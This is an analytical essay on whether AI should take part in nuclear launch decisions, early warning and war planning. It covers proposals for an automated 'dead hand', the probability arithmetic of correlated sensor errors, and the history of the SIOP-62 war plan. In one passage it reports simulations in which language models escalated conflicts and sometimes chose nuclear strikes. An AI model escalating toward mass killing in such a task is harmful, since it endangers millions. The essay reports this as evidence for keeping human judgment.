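Nuclear threats succeed when nobody has to carry them out. An adversary has a reason to hold back only if doing so will affect what the other side does. Someone on the other side must therefore be able to notice restraint, hear an offer and change the plan. Drawing on Bernard Brodie and Thomas Schelling, two founders of nuclear strategy, Orlando argues that deterrence depends on time, communication and the ability to reassess. Schwartz and Horowitz also note that nobody can bargain or reason with a computer as they can with a person.

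To bargain, a human leader must hold final authority and keep it after the first strike. The leader also needs working links to both the adversary and the country's own forces. A leader who can order a launch but cannot then reach the submarines to stop further strikes has nothing to offer in return for a ceasefire.

### Where the reasons conflict

Error-catching and legitimacy can conflict when an officer doubts a warning. An officer who withholds the warning may prevent a war but also takes the decision away from the leader. Orlando admires people who departed from their instructions because something seemed wrong. Someone who cared more about legitimacy would want the officer to pass on the warning along with the doubts. That seems the better rule in general, but it is dangerous if the leaders are likely to ignore the doubts. Orlando believes Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have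 ordered a launch.

Careful checking also leaves a leader less time for other things. On Blair's timetable, the president is already deliberating when the radar data arrive. A president who waits for them is more likely to find out if the warning is false, but has less time to consider what the strike would do or to call the other side's leader.

Accountability can also suffer if many people share the judgment. Three independent teams are more likely than one to find an error, but if they all miss it, perhaps nobody will feel responsible.

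### The case for an automatic response

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), two American nuclear deterrence specialists, argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". They argued this because they think newer weapons are shrinking the time available to respond. They quote a RAND engineer, Rich Moore, who thinks a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might disable parts of the command system before anyone could respond.

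Lowther and McGiffin also argue that deterrence depends on what an adversary believes. If Russia or China thought it could strike before the president could respond, it might be more willing to try. They therefore propose that the president decide in advance how to answer different attacks. AI would detect the attack, choose the matching response and direct it. They compare this with Perimeter, the Soviet semi-automatic retaliation system, but point out that their system would also assess the attack and determine the response itself.

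Lowther and McGiffin also set out three alternatives. The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, for example by putting missiles on roads and railways. It could improve its intelligence and strike first when an attack seemed imminent. Or it could place weapons close to its adversaries, so that they too had little time to decide and might agree to arms control. Lowther and McGiffin saw serious drawbacks in each, but they acknowledged that AI was "no panacea". They were less concerned with which option the government chose than with the fact that current plans did not deal with shrinking decision time.

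About five years later, they described the system in more detail in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. After an election, the new president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and show the president the preselected response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to a preselected response and authorise that response. The president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the adversary. Several differently designed algorithms would assess the data, and a human would step in if they disagreed.

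Lowther and McGiffin report that presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises, so a president might face the decision without any practice. Working through the options in peacetime would give the president more time to understand them. This part of the proposal is sensible even for someone who rejects the rest, since it does not require an automatic mode.

In automatic mode, the president approves a response to an imagined attack, and software later determines whether a real attack is similar enough to trigger it. A president might choose a large retaliation for "a major attack on American cities" without anticipating that the warning could come during peace talks, or that the attacker's identity could be in doubt. Choosing in advance may satisfy legitimacy and a weak form of answerability, but it cannot settle whether the strike is necessary when the time comes, and it leaves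 the adversary nobody to bargain with after launching.

Having several algorithms helps only if they make different mistakes. If they all learned from similar data, or all rely on the same satellite, they could all report the same false attack, and no human would step in because their results would match. An automatic system would also give hackers a more dangerous target. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer in which many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in an opponent's nuclear command chose to do so.

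A country whose submarines will survive an attack also does not have to respond within six minutes. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, expects states confident in their ability to retaliate to be less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways. ChinaTalk's interview includes the similar view that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command but the United States does not. Lowther and McGiffin could answer that surviving weapons are useless if the leaders are dead and the communications have failed. This is a real problem, but more robust communications and a clear human line of succession would address it without having a machine judge the attack. Luke O'Brien also rejected the proposal for an American dead hand in *Whither Skynet?* (2019), published within a month of the first article.

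### Do people make more mistakes than machines?

Having a human check for errors helps only if people improve on the machine's judgment, and supporters of automation can dispute that they do. A person woken at night may panic, misread a display or follow the group. Software can compare huge amounts of sensor data in seconds, and Lowther and McGiffin value its ability to assess options "in a thoroughly unemotional manner". Better warning software could raise fewer false alarms and miss fewer real attacks. If it became clearly more accurate than officers, a human check might add more errors than it removed.

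Nobody can yet show that this has happened for nuclear attack. Engineers can test how well software detects missile launches, because states test missiles and launch space rockets. But they have no record of real nuclear wars with which to train or test a system that judges whether a country has begun one. A low error rate on ordinary launches may be a poor guide to how the software would handle a strange event in the middle of a crisis. The moon caused the 1960 radar warning, which gave a 99.9 per cent certainty of attack.

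Orlando adds that AI handles new situations badly and struggles to recognise its own errors. Some of his evidence is weak. He cites CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from bots, and GPT-4's inability to explain its thinking, but GPT-4 dates from 2023 and later systems may do better at both.

He also cites research in which most of the language models studied escalated simulated conflicts, even from neutral starting points, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers mentions a King's College London study in which models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulations. The difference suggests that results depend heavily on the models and the set-up. These simulations are a good reason not to let a language model choose a strike, but they are poor evidence about warning software, which has the much narrower job of recognising a launch.

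Even a very accurate machine would address only one of the reasons for human control. Its accuracy might justify giving software more of the detection work, but would leave open who should answer for the launch, whether the strike was worth the deaths it would cause, and how the adversary could negotiate.

### Automation as a way to make threats believable

Some threats are hard to believe because carrying them out would be irrational. If Russia fired a nuclear weapon at Britain, it would risk nuclear retaliation, so Britain might assume that a Russian threat to do so was a bluff. Schelling compared nuclear standoffs to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other can see it. Handing a launch decision to a computer might make a threat believable in the same way,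 because the leader could no longer back down.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea with three survey experiments in Britain. They reported all three in the 2025 preprint, published them in the journal International Organization in January 2026 and summarised them that August in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*.

Respondents read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision to launch. In the other, Russian AI would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected the NATO attack, and British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on.

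In the first experiment, the text also stated outright that Putin, or a computer, "would make the final decision". Schwartz and Horowitz removed this sentence from the later two experiments to make the contrast less stark. Each member of the public saw one of the two versions, while each MP saw both, in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the one under Putin's control.

| Respondents | Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to back down | Estimated risk of accidental nuclear use |
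|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher: 20% strongly opposed defying the threat, against 10.9% | Over 13 percentage points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (0.56 points higher) | Higher: support for defying the threat about 9 percentage points lower | No significant difference (1.61 points higher) |

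The results for MPs matter most because MPs are closer to real decisions. They did not find the automated threat more believable but were somewhat more willing to give in to it, though the difference was only 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. In summarizing the results, the August article reports that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, but does not mention that MPs did not find them more credible.

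Making the threat explicit raised MPs' estimates of the chance of nuclear use more than automating it did. On average, they put the chance at 34.3 per cent after a vague warning from Putin, 38.5 per cent when he made an open threat but kept control, and 39.1 per cent when he automated it. Automation also did not persuade all of the public to give in. In the first experiment, between 42 and 47 per cent still supported defying Putin.

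The experiments have other limits. They tested one scenario in one country, and what people support in a survey may differ from what a government does under threat. Respondents were also told that the system was on, but a real government would have trouble proving this because an adversary could suspect a hidden override. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a demonstration or public and private statements might help, and that even an uncertain claim could add to the fear. They do not recommend automation, and they warn that it might tempt other states.

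The findings also give little direct support to Lowther and McGiffin. The experiments concern a state that uses nuclear threats to protect an invasion, whereas Lowther and McGiffin want to guarantee retaliation after a nuclear attack. A threat to retaliate is already easier to believe, so automation can add less to its credibility.

Orlando accepts that automation could strengthen deterrence, because attackers are less likely to strike if they suspect that retaliation will be automatic and free of human hesitation. Yet he concludes that AI in launch decisions would bring nuclear states no security benefit and would expose everyone to catastrophic risk. Both claims can hold if suspicion alone is enough to deter, because a state could then benefit without building the system. If the system has to be real, Orlando has conceded a benefit, and his case must rest on the risks being greater. They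 probably are, because the threat is believable only if nobody can call off the launch, even when the warning is false. If both sides adopted such systems, neither could stop its own launch.

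## Human judgment in warning and attack assessment

A false warning is dangerous whether a machine or a president gives the launch order, so a great deal depends on the people who judge warnings first. According to Blair's timetable, US warning teams have about three minutes between the satellite's first signal and their first report. Software already does part of their work, and the US armed forces want it to do more.

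### From a hot spot to a statement of confidence

Warning starts with raw data from infrared satellites, which measure heat over a large part of the Earth, and ground radars, which send out radio pulses and record the echoes. Most of what these sensors pick up comes from fires, aircraft, satellites, equipment faults and sunlight on clouds, not from missiles.

In the next step, detection, software compares each signal with a threshold and reports those that exceed it. A lower threshold catches fainter missiles but causes more false alarms. People choose the threshold long before any crisis, so their view of whether a missed missile or a false alarm is worse affects every later warning.

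A single detection may be a flicker, so software joins successive detections into a track, an estimate of one object's path and speed. Two missiles flying close together can look like one, which matters because the number of missiles is a main clue to the size of an attack. Existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects", according to *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a call for software proposals from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology.

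Classification means working out whether sensors have detected a ballistic missile, a rocket carrying a satellite, a piece of debris or nothing at all. Machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples, could help. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, suggests comparing the infra-red signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile.

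Crews then compare the satellite and radar evidence. The two kinds of sensor use different physics, so few things can cause a false alarm in both. Sunlight on a cloud may look like a missile's hot plume to a satellite, but it gives a radar no missile to track. The moon caused a false alarm on a radar in 1960, but it has no plume for a satellite to detect. Warning teams make their first report before they can compare the two, because a ground radar cannot detect a missile until it has climbed above the horizon.

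That report rates confidence that an attack is under way as "no", "medium" or "high". A single word has to cover the state of the equipment, the quality of the tracks and the crew's opinion of what the other country is doing. "High confidence" might mean that the sensors are working well and have detected something like a missile, or that the officers believe a nuclear war has begun. A president who is told the first but understands the second could make a terrible mistake.

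### What people add to the sensor data

Agahi describes existing US early-warning systems as semi-automated. Machines detect and track possible launches, and people interpret the information and assess the threat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a summary of a workshop with 30 specialists and officials, adds that the United States uses "classic AI" (rules-based software) to combine early-warning data from several command centres.

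People first have to judge whether the equipment is working. They can call the sensor site, ask whether anyone is running a test, and check whether a country has announced a space launch. Software could take over some of this. Agahi suggests that AI could look for unusual sensor readings that point to a fault, which would be useful because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

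People also have to judge the purpose of a real missile. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe an "entanglement problem" in which conventional and nuclear forces share launch platforms, command posts and decision-support systems. If a missile can carry either kind of warhead, its track does not show which one it has. Officers have to infer the warhead type from the target, the state of the conflict and what they know of the other side's forces.

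Recent wars have made attack assessment harder. In *On the Precipice*, Hays (2026) cites Israeli interceptions of Houthi missiles in space and large conventional exchanges between India and Pakistan, and argues that the 1960s designers of the US system did not plan for such cases. Satellites that once detected mostly tests and space launches now also detect missiles fired in combat, nearly all of them at other countries.

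Above all, people judge whether an attack makes political sense. On the day of the 1960 false alarm, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for the UN General Assembly, so a Soviet attack on North America would have been very strange. A crew could not have learned this from the radar data. Agahi argues more generally that AI may detect launches well but lack the political and military context needed to tell whether one is a real threat.

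Judging a warning by whether an attack seems politically plausible can also mislead officers. An attacker who wants surprise will try to strike when nobody expects it, and governments do things that look irrational from outside. An officer who dismissed every implausible warning would miss such an attack. Political judgment should therefore affect how much evidence officers demand, but it should not settle the question alone.

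### What one warning proves, and what a second adds

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how to combine sensor evidence with political judgment. It needs three inputs: the probability of an attack before the warning came (the prior), the chance that the sensor gives a warning if there is an attack (the detection rate), and the chance that it gives one if there is no attack (the false-alarm rate).

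Suppose the prior is 1 in 10,000, the detection rate is 99 per cent and the false-alarm rate is 1 in 1,000. These inputs are illustrative and do not describe any real system. The probability of an attack after one warning is then:

(0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09

In ten million occasions like this one, an attack would be under way on 1,000, and the sensor would detect 990 of them. On the other 9,999,000 there would be no attack, but the sensor would give about 9,999 false alarms. Only 990 of the nearly 11,000 warnings would be real, so the warning makes an attack about 9 per cent likely.

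A warning from this sensor has only a 9 per cent chance of being true, even though an engineer could truthfully say that the sensor stays silent 99.9 per cent of the time when there is no attack. A listener might mistake the engineer's figure for the probability that a warning is true. A 9 per cent chance of nuclear attack is ample reason to alert senior officers but a very poor reason to launch.

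Now suppose a second sensor has the same rates and its mistakes are unrelated to the first sensor's. It confirms about 980 of the 990 real attacks but repeats only about 10 of the 9,999 false alarms. When both sensors give a warning, the probability of an attack rises to about 99 per cent. This is why the US rule calls for two sources that use different physical principles.

The result changes if both sensors' data pass through one AI model. The model might have learned the same wrong pattern for both, or the first alert might make it more likely to classify unclear radar data as a missile. Suppose the second sensor therefore repeats half of the first one's false alarms. It still confirms about 980 real attacks, but now also about 5,000 false ones. Officers see two sensors agreeing, just as before, but the probability of an attack is only about 16 per cent.

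In this example, an attack is more likely than not only if the second sensor repeats no more than about one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms. Officers who do not know how often the two sensors fail together cannot tell whether they are in the 16 per cent case or the 99 per cent case.

Political judgment affects the calculation through the prior. The table repeats the calculation for the same sensors with a much lower prior, as in a quiet week, and a much higher one, as in a severe crisis.

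| Chance of attack before any warning | After one warning | After two independent warnings | After two warnings, if the second repeats half the false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 49% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 99% | 16% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

In the severe crisis, a single warning makes an attack 91 per cent likely if the prior probability of attack really is 1 in 100. If officers have misread the crisis and the true figure is 1 in 10,000, they will be ten times too confident, and they could not detect this political misjudgement from two sensors, even if both worked perfectly. No one can measure the prior, because there is no record of nuclear attacks to count. A person has to estimate it, or a programmer has to write an estimate into the software in advance.

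By the same arithmetic, if AI software cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, a single warning would make an attack about 50 per cent likely instead of 9, given the original prior. But if both sensors used that software and the second repeated half of the first one's false alarms, two warnings would make an attack only about 66 per cent likely. Two warnings from the older sensors would make it 99 per cent likely, as long as the sensors failed independently. A state could therefore improve each of its sensors and still make two warnings together weaker evidence of an attack.

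### Where AI stands in US warning

In his March 2025 Senate testimony, Cotton treated AI in nuclear systems mostly as a future development. Hays quotes him as seeing opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML [machine learning] into the nuclear systems architecture". Cotton also asked for data scientists who knew AI. Saltini and colleagues note that his statement was the first from the command to devote a section to nuclear command systems and AI, and that he called AI "central" to modernising those systems, including for collecting and processing data.

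In March 2026 his successor called AI "integral" to the command's mission. According to the Arms Control Association, the remark referred to a Pentagon initiative to build an "AI-first" workforce. It may therefore cover a lot of ordinary staff work as well as the analysis of sensor data.

The Defense Innovation Unit's September 2026 call for proposals asks for software that combines live video, satellite imagery, radar, other sensor feeds and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. The software should attribute events to particular actors and send alerts with confidence scores. It must display data within five seconds of receiving it, and preferably within two. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) presents the project mainly as an aid to missile defence, where crews must decide quickly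 how to use scarce interceptors.

The project description does not mention nuclear warning, so it would be wrong to call this a nuclear system. But the project covers the same kinds of data and steps as nuclear warning, from detection to attribution, and a tool that worked well for missile defence would be an obvious candidate for that role. The unit wants alerts that can support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". Whoever set up the workflow, perhaps years after the purchase, would decide whether the same alert went to an analyst who must approve it or straight to another machine.

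The unit also requires "transparent reasoning" and data provenance, a record of where each piece of data came from. Provenance would help officers see whether two apparently separate reports share a source, but not whether one model had misread two separate sources in the same way. To judge that risk, the buyers would have to test how often the model's errors on radar and satellite data coincide. The unit asks for documentation that would let the government evaluate the models, but not for this test.

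Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judged in June that putting AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They mention some progress, such as AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems, but think the department is focusing mainly on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. STRATCOM seems keener. Its head, Correll, wants the department to adopt machine learning and AI for "decision and warfighting advantage", according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. Both accounts can be right, since a commander may want a technology the department has not prioritized.

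Shanahan writes that no state seems to plan on putting AI directly into nuclear command, but a Federation of American Scientists workshop found that early warning already uses it. These claims appear to conflict, probably because they rely on different definitions of AI. The workshop counted rule-based software as AI, while Shanahan was writing mainly about newer systems that learn from data. The workshop also found that much of the US system is too old to support modern AI immediately.

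Saltini and colleagues go further, judging it highly likely that integration of cutting-edge AI has begun. They base this partly on OpenAI's and Anthropic's work with the US nuclear weapons laboratories. That work is weak evidence about warning, because the laboratories do research and do not run the warning centres, and Anthropic described its project as a study of how language models might add to or reduce nuclear risks. Northrop Grumman's software for false missile tracks is better evidence, though it was in development in 2024 and may or may not be in service now.

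Much less is public about other countries. Saltini and colleagues describe China's nuclear command system as simpler than the American and Russian ones and free of Cold War hardware, so China could add new technology faster. They also report concern that the more centralised systems of India and Pakistan have single points of failure. In any state with few independent sensors, one faulty model could affect all the evidence its leaders have.

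### How AI outside the nuclear system could change an assessment

Shanahan's main argument concerns the ordinary intelligence and military systems that surround nuclear command. Suppose an image-recognition model, like those in the Pentagon's Project Maven, mistakes a routine convoy for mobile missile launchers leaving their base. An analyst includes this in a report. A second analyst asks a language model to summarise recent reports, and the summary describes "signs of missile dispersal". A third analyst reads both documents and treats them as separate indications. When officers at the warning centre read about the dispersal, they cannot tell from the text that all the evidence comes from one model's mistake.

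The mistake has raised the officers' prior estimate of the probability of an attack. If it moved that estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, a single false alarm would seem 91 per cent likely to be a real attack instead of 9 per cent. This could happen even if the satellites and the nuclear command software contained no AI and worked as designed, so a government that banned AI from its nuclear command system would still face this danger.

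Shanahan also warns that when several AI models pass their outputs to one another, a small error in one can grow in the next. AI agents, which carry out tasks across networks with little supervision, would make errors even harder to trace. Adversaries could fake recordings of a leader or tailor disinformation to distort the signs that intelligence agencies watch for. Another risk he raises is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence, which he expects to be worse under stress.

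Bad intelligence reached leaders long before modern AI, including through the Soviet VRYAN program. Shanahan accepts that some of the effects he describes might not differ much from past ones, and he gives no case of AI distorting a nuclear assessment. He also relies partly on the weakness of 2025 language models, which he found too brittle and opaque for such work, but newer models are considerably better.

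Better models would not remove the problem. Even a very accurate model will make some errors, and if ten analysts use it, all ten may repeat them. Ten analysts working separately would also make mistakes, but they are less likely to make the same one. Officers can allow for a shared source only if they know about it, and Shanahan argues that they may not know.

Scharre and Depp's finding is less reassuring than it seems, because they see the Pentagon concentrating its AI work in intelligence analysis and planning, the areas from which Shanahan expects the hidden influence to come. Agahi gives a cautionary example from conventional war, the 2026 US campaign against Iran, in which the military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify targets. On 28 February, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people. Agahi links the strike to the danger of relying on AI assessments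 without properly verifying the intelligence behind them. The case concerns targeting, not attack warning, and the link alone does not establish that an AI error caused the strike.

Shanahan wants military and intelligence leaders to trace these influences now, ranking them from the most likely to the most dangerous, because nobody may have time in a crisis to ask how AI shaped a report. He considers exercises and war games essential but insufficient, since no simulation captures the whole nuclear command system. Tracing the influences would be slow and would need frequent updating as agencies adopted new tools.

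### Does AI buy time?

Supporters of AI in early warning argue that it would give leaders more time. If software interprets the data faster, people have more minutes left in which to think. Whether this is true depends on a simple subtraction:

time gained = processing time saved − extra time spent checking the output

On Blair's timetable, warning teams report about three minutes after detection, so even instant software could save only about three minutes at this step. It could not make the radar detect the missile sooner, and the next five minutes go largely to reaching people and connecting them to a call. If software cut the three minutes to half a minute, the president would gain a minute and a half if officers spent one extra minute checking its output, but would lose a minute and a half if they spent four.

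*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) argues that checking an AI system's alerts could take as much time as the system saves, or more. The paper reasons that tests can show how accurate a system is on average, but not whether a particular alert is right. Because one rare false alarm could lead to an unjustified nuclear attack, officers would have to check every alert, even from a very accurate system.

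Their second reason is that AI can make mistakes no person would make. Engineers have exposed such mistakes by deliberately looking for inputs that fool AI, and nobody can rule out similar ones in missile warning. An officer therefore cannot assume that the software will get the easy cases right. The third reason is that much AI processing is opaque. Officers may need to understand why the system raised an alert before they can judge it, and that takes time.

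Amoroso and colleagues do not think a state could skip the checks, because someone needs enough good-quality time to judge whether self-defence is necessary and proportionate. They also raise the little-studied problem of "putative" self-defence, in which a state honestly but wrongly believes it is under attack. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake can justify the use of force. If it can, a state that had not tried to verify an AI warning would presumably find it harder to argue that its mistake was reasonable.

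The best reply is that officers already spend time checking, and would do so with or without AI. They compare satellite data with radar, call sensor sites and ask about test launches. Only the extra checking that AI makes necessary should count against it. Amoroso and colleagues do not measure how long this extra checking would take, and they claim only that it "may" cancel the gain. Some of the checking could also happen while the conference call assembles, so it would not delay the president.

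AI might also shorten the time needed to check an alarm. If software identified a faulty sensor within seconds, officers could dismiss the alarm without waking anyone. Ending false alarms sooner may be AI's most useful contribution, and it would help even if the president had no more time than before to respond to a real attack. This works only if the fault-finding software does not share the weaknesses of the software that raised the alarm.

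The argument for AI is stronger when analysts have days to check its output than when they have minutes. Saltini and colleagues say early-warning systems might detect unusual activity in an adversary's forces. If AI detected such activity three days before analysts would have, they could spend a day checking it and still be two days ahead. Participants in the workshop at the Federation of American Scientists were similarly less worried about AI outputs that people can validate without time pressure than about those meant to support a rapid decision.

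But leaders may use the time AI saves to act sooner instead of thinking longer. Some workshop participants feared that fast AI analysis would encourage faster decisions and speed up the whole conflict. If each side expected the other to decide in two minutes, both might feel that they had to do the same.

The participants also pointed out that governments can gain decision time in other ways, and that no US guidance exists for comparing AI with those alternatives. For example, a country with submarines that can survive an attack could stop relying on launching before the enemy's warheads land. Software can add at most about three minutes to the first assessment. A president who was prepared to wait for the first explosions would have hours to find out whether the warning was true, but might lose the missiles in their silos.

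## War plans and option menus as decisions made in advance

A president who believes a warning still has to choose a response from the strike plans on the option menu. Months or years earlier, planners chose each strike's targets, the number of weapons and the order of attack, without knowing what the crisis would be about.

GAO's *Strategic Weapons* (1991), a fact sheet from the US Congress's audit office, is the fullest official description of their work. It explains how the military wrote the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the US plan for nuclear war. GAO's staff interviewed planners but never saw the policy documents, so they could not fully verify what officials told them. GAO (2012) found that the process for writing the guidance had stayed the same, although the structure of the plan and the categories and number of targets had changed.

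### From presidential guidance to aimpoints

The process starts with a short presidential directive. The one in force in 1991, which Ronald Reagan had issued ten years earlier, asked for a range of attack options, named broad categories of targets and required the military to hold some weapons in reserve. The defense secretary turned this into policy guidance of fewer than 20 pages, which the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff expanded into an annex of about 250. The annex set how many options the president would have, what each should achieve and when a president could use it.

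The Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff then wrote the plan at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, STRATCOM's predecessor. Each edition took about 18 months.

| Step | Human judgment | Who made it in 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential guidance | What should nuclear weapons achieve, and what alternatives to an all-out strike should exist? | The president, after a National Security Council study |
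| Targeting policy | Which assumptions, kinds of target and limits on civilian damage apply? | The defense secretary, advised by civilian and military staff |
| Structure of the menu | How many options, and what is each for? | The chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Target list | Which installations fit the guidance? | Target planners, using a Defense Intelligence Agency inventory |
| Required damage | How badly must a strike damage each kind of target? | The chairman, in the annex |
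| Weapon assignment | Which weapons, and how many, for each aimpoint? | Target planners, using commanders' estimates of reliability |
| Timing | How can the weapons arrive without spoiling one another's effect? | Target planners |
| Approval | Does the plan follow the guidance? | The chairman, with a civilian review of a summary |
| Choice | Which option, if any? | The president |

Computers already did part of this planning in 1991. One model searched for aimpoints where the smallest suitable weapon would do the required damage. Another estimated the plan's "damage expectancy", which is the probability that a weapon arrives and detonates multiplied by the probability that it then does the required damage. The probability of arrival combines the estimated probabilities that the weapon survives until launch, works, and gets through the enemy's defences.

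Suppose each of those three estimates is 90 per cent. The probability of arrival is then about 73 per cent. If a weapon that arrives has an 80 per cent chance of doing the required damage, its damage expectancy is about 58 per cent. Planners who want a damage expectancy of at least 90 per cent must assign three such weapons, assuming one weapon's failure does not make another's more likely. If an analyst then decides the target is stronger than he thought and lowers the 80 per cent to 65, the planners need four weapons.

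This can happen without any change to the target. GAO reports that US estimates of the hardness of some Soviet targets changed several times, and that only one of these changes resulted from Soviet work to strengthen the targets. GAO also notes that planners tended to be conservative because they wanted to be sure of destroying their targets. In this calculation, a cautious estimate leads to a larger attack.

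### What the first plan left out

Before 1960 the US Air Force, the Navy and the regional commands made their own nuclear plans, and several of them often aimed at the same target. In 1959 Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, proposed a single plan. He wanted nuclear operations "pre-planned for automatic execution to the maximum extent possible", with little reliance on communications once a war had begun. The first such plan, SIOP-62, took effect in April 1961. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, traces its development.

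Under SIOP-62, the United States could send over 3,200 nuclear weapons against 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries if it struck first. If it retaliated against a Soviet attack, its forces on high alert would send 1,706 weapons against 725 targets. The targets included at least 130 cities. Burr cites the historian Fred Kaplan's figures of 175 million Soviet and Chinese deaths from the alert force and 285 million from the whole force. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) gives a different estimate of 108 million Soviet, 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Polish deaths.

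The required level of damage did much to make the attack so large. From censored documents, Burr infers that an early draft of the targeting policy called for a 90 per cent probability of severe damage to Soviet and Chinese nuclear forces. Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, told the new defense secretary, Robert McNamara, that lowering this kind of requirement to 70 per cent would halve the forces needed, while raising it to 99 per cent would double them. The arithmetic bears him out. If each weapon succeeds independently with probability p, the number needed is:

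log(1 − required probability) ÷ log(1 − p)

The ratio between the numbers of weapons needed to meet two requirements does not depend on p. Lowering the requirement from 90 to 70 per cent multiplies the number of weapons by log 0.3 ÷ log 0.1, or about 0.52, while raising it from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies the number by exactly 2. Changing a percentage in a policy paper that the Joint Chiefs approved could therefore roughly halve or double the number of weapons used in an attack on a continent.

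The planners also counted only blast damage, ignoring fire and radiation. By their criteria, a city like Nagasaki required three 80-kiloton weapons, which together had about eleven times the explosive power of the single bomb that had destroyed Nagasaki. They counted no damage from weapons that missed their targets, though Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, pointed out that "misses will kill a lot of Russians and Chinese".

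The plan also treated communist countries as one enemy. According to Kaplan, whose account Burr retells, General David Shoup of the Marine Corps asked whether there was an option to leave China out if it was not fighting. General Thomas Power, the plan's director, reportedly replied that he hoped nobody would think of that, because it would "really screw up the plan". Shoup answered that a plan that killed millions of Chinese "when it isn't even their war" was not a good plan.

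Power had a technical reason. The plan timed early strikes to destroy air defences and open corridors for later bombers, so removing some targets could expose the aircraft that followed. The planning staff maintained that leaving out any category of targets would make the whole plan less effective. A president could have asked for a war without China, but the staff had designed the plan to work best when carried out in full.

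Other senior commanders objected while still in office. Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, worried that fallout from American weapons would endanger his own side. Vice-Admiral Fitzhugh Lee, acting head of the Atlantic Command, wanted to be able to stop the attack partway or spare some targets. General George Decker, the Army's chief of staff, complained that the plan used whatever forces were available instead of starting from precise objectives. *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the text of a Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing for President Kennedy, supports Decker's reading, since it describes the plan as the "optimum employment of the US atomic delivery forces".

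The Army and Navy were competing with the Air Force for control of nuclear planning, so there is reason to treat some of this criticism with care. But George Kistiakowsky, President Eisenhower's science adviser, did not represent any of the services, and he also concluded that the damage requirements might produce overkill. He still recommended putting the plan into effect as the best anyone could expect in the circumstances.

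Eisenhower had complained about excessive destruction since at least 1958. After hearing Kistiakowsky's findings, he told his naval aide that the plan frightened the devil out of him. He had the authority to reject it, but his term was ending and the alternative was a return to uncoordinated plans. The defense secretary and the military chiefs had little time to review the finished plan in late 1960, and the chiefs approved it about a week after their main briefing.

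### Presidents ask for smaller options

John F. Kennedy inherited the plan and soon faced a crisis over Berlin. In a memorandum quoted in The American Prospect (1994), an adviser told him that before deciding on nuclear war he was "entitled to know concretely what nuclear war is likely to mean". The adviser also asked the Pentagon to analyse "possible gradations" of the American response. Kennedy and his staff briefly considered a limited first strike on Soviet military targets, according to Burr's *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (2001). Advisers could sketch this alternative to the menu over a crisis that lasted months, but a president with seven minutes could not have done so.

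Kennedy also depended on the Pentagon to carry out the plan he had. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on his briefings quotes a 1962 record that the president "could not implement the SIOP without consultation with Defense". For that reason, his emergency briefcase lacked certain information that is still secret.

McNamara pressed for more flexibility, and the Joint Chiefs agreed to let a president withhold some strikes or attack only military targets, but they were reluctant to change the plan's basic character. The next edition, SIOP-63, still contained attacks so large that an insider called it "five choices for massive retaliation". The National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (2007) also describes the first plan revised under McNamara as massively destructive.

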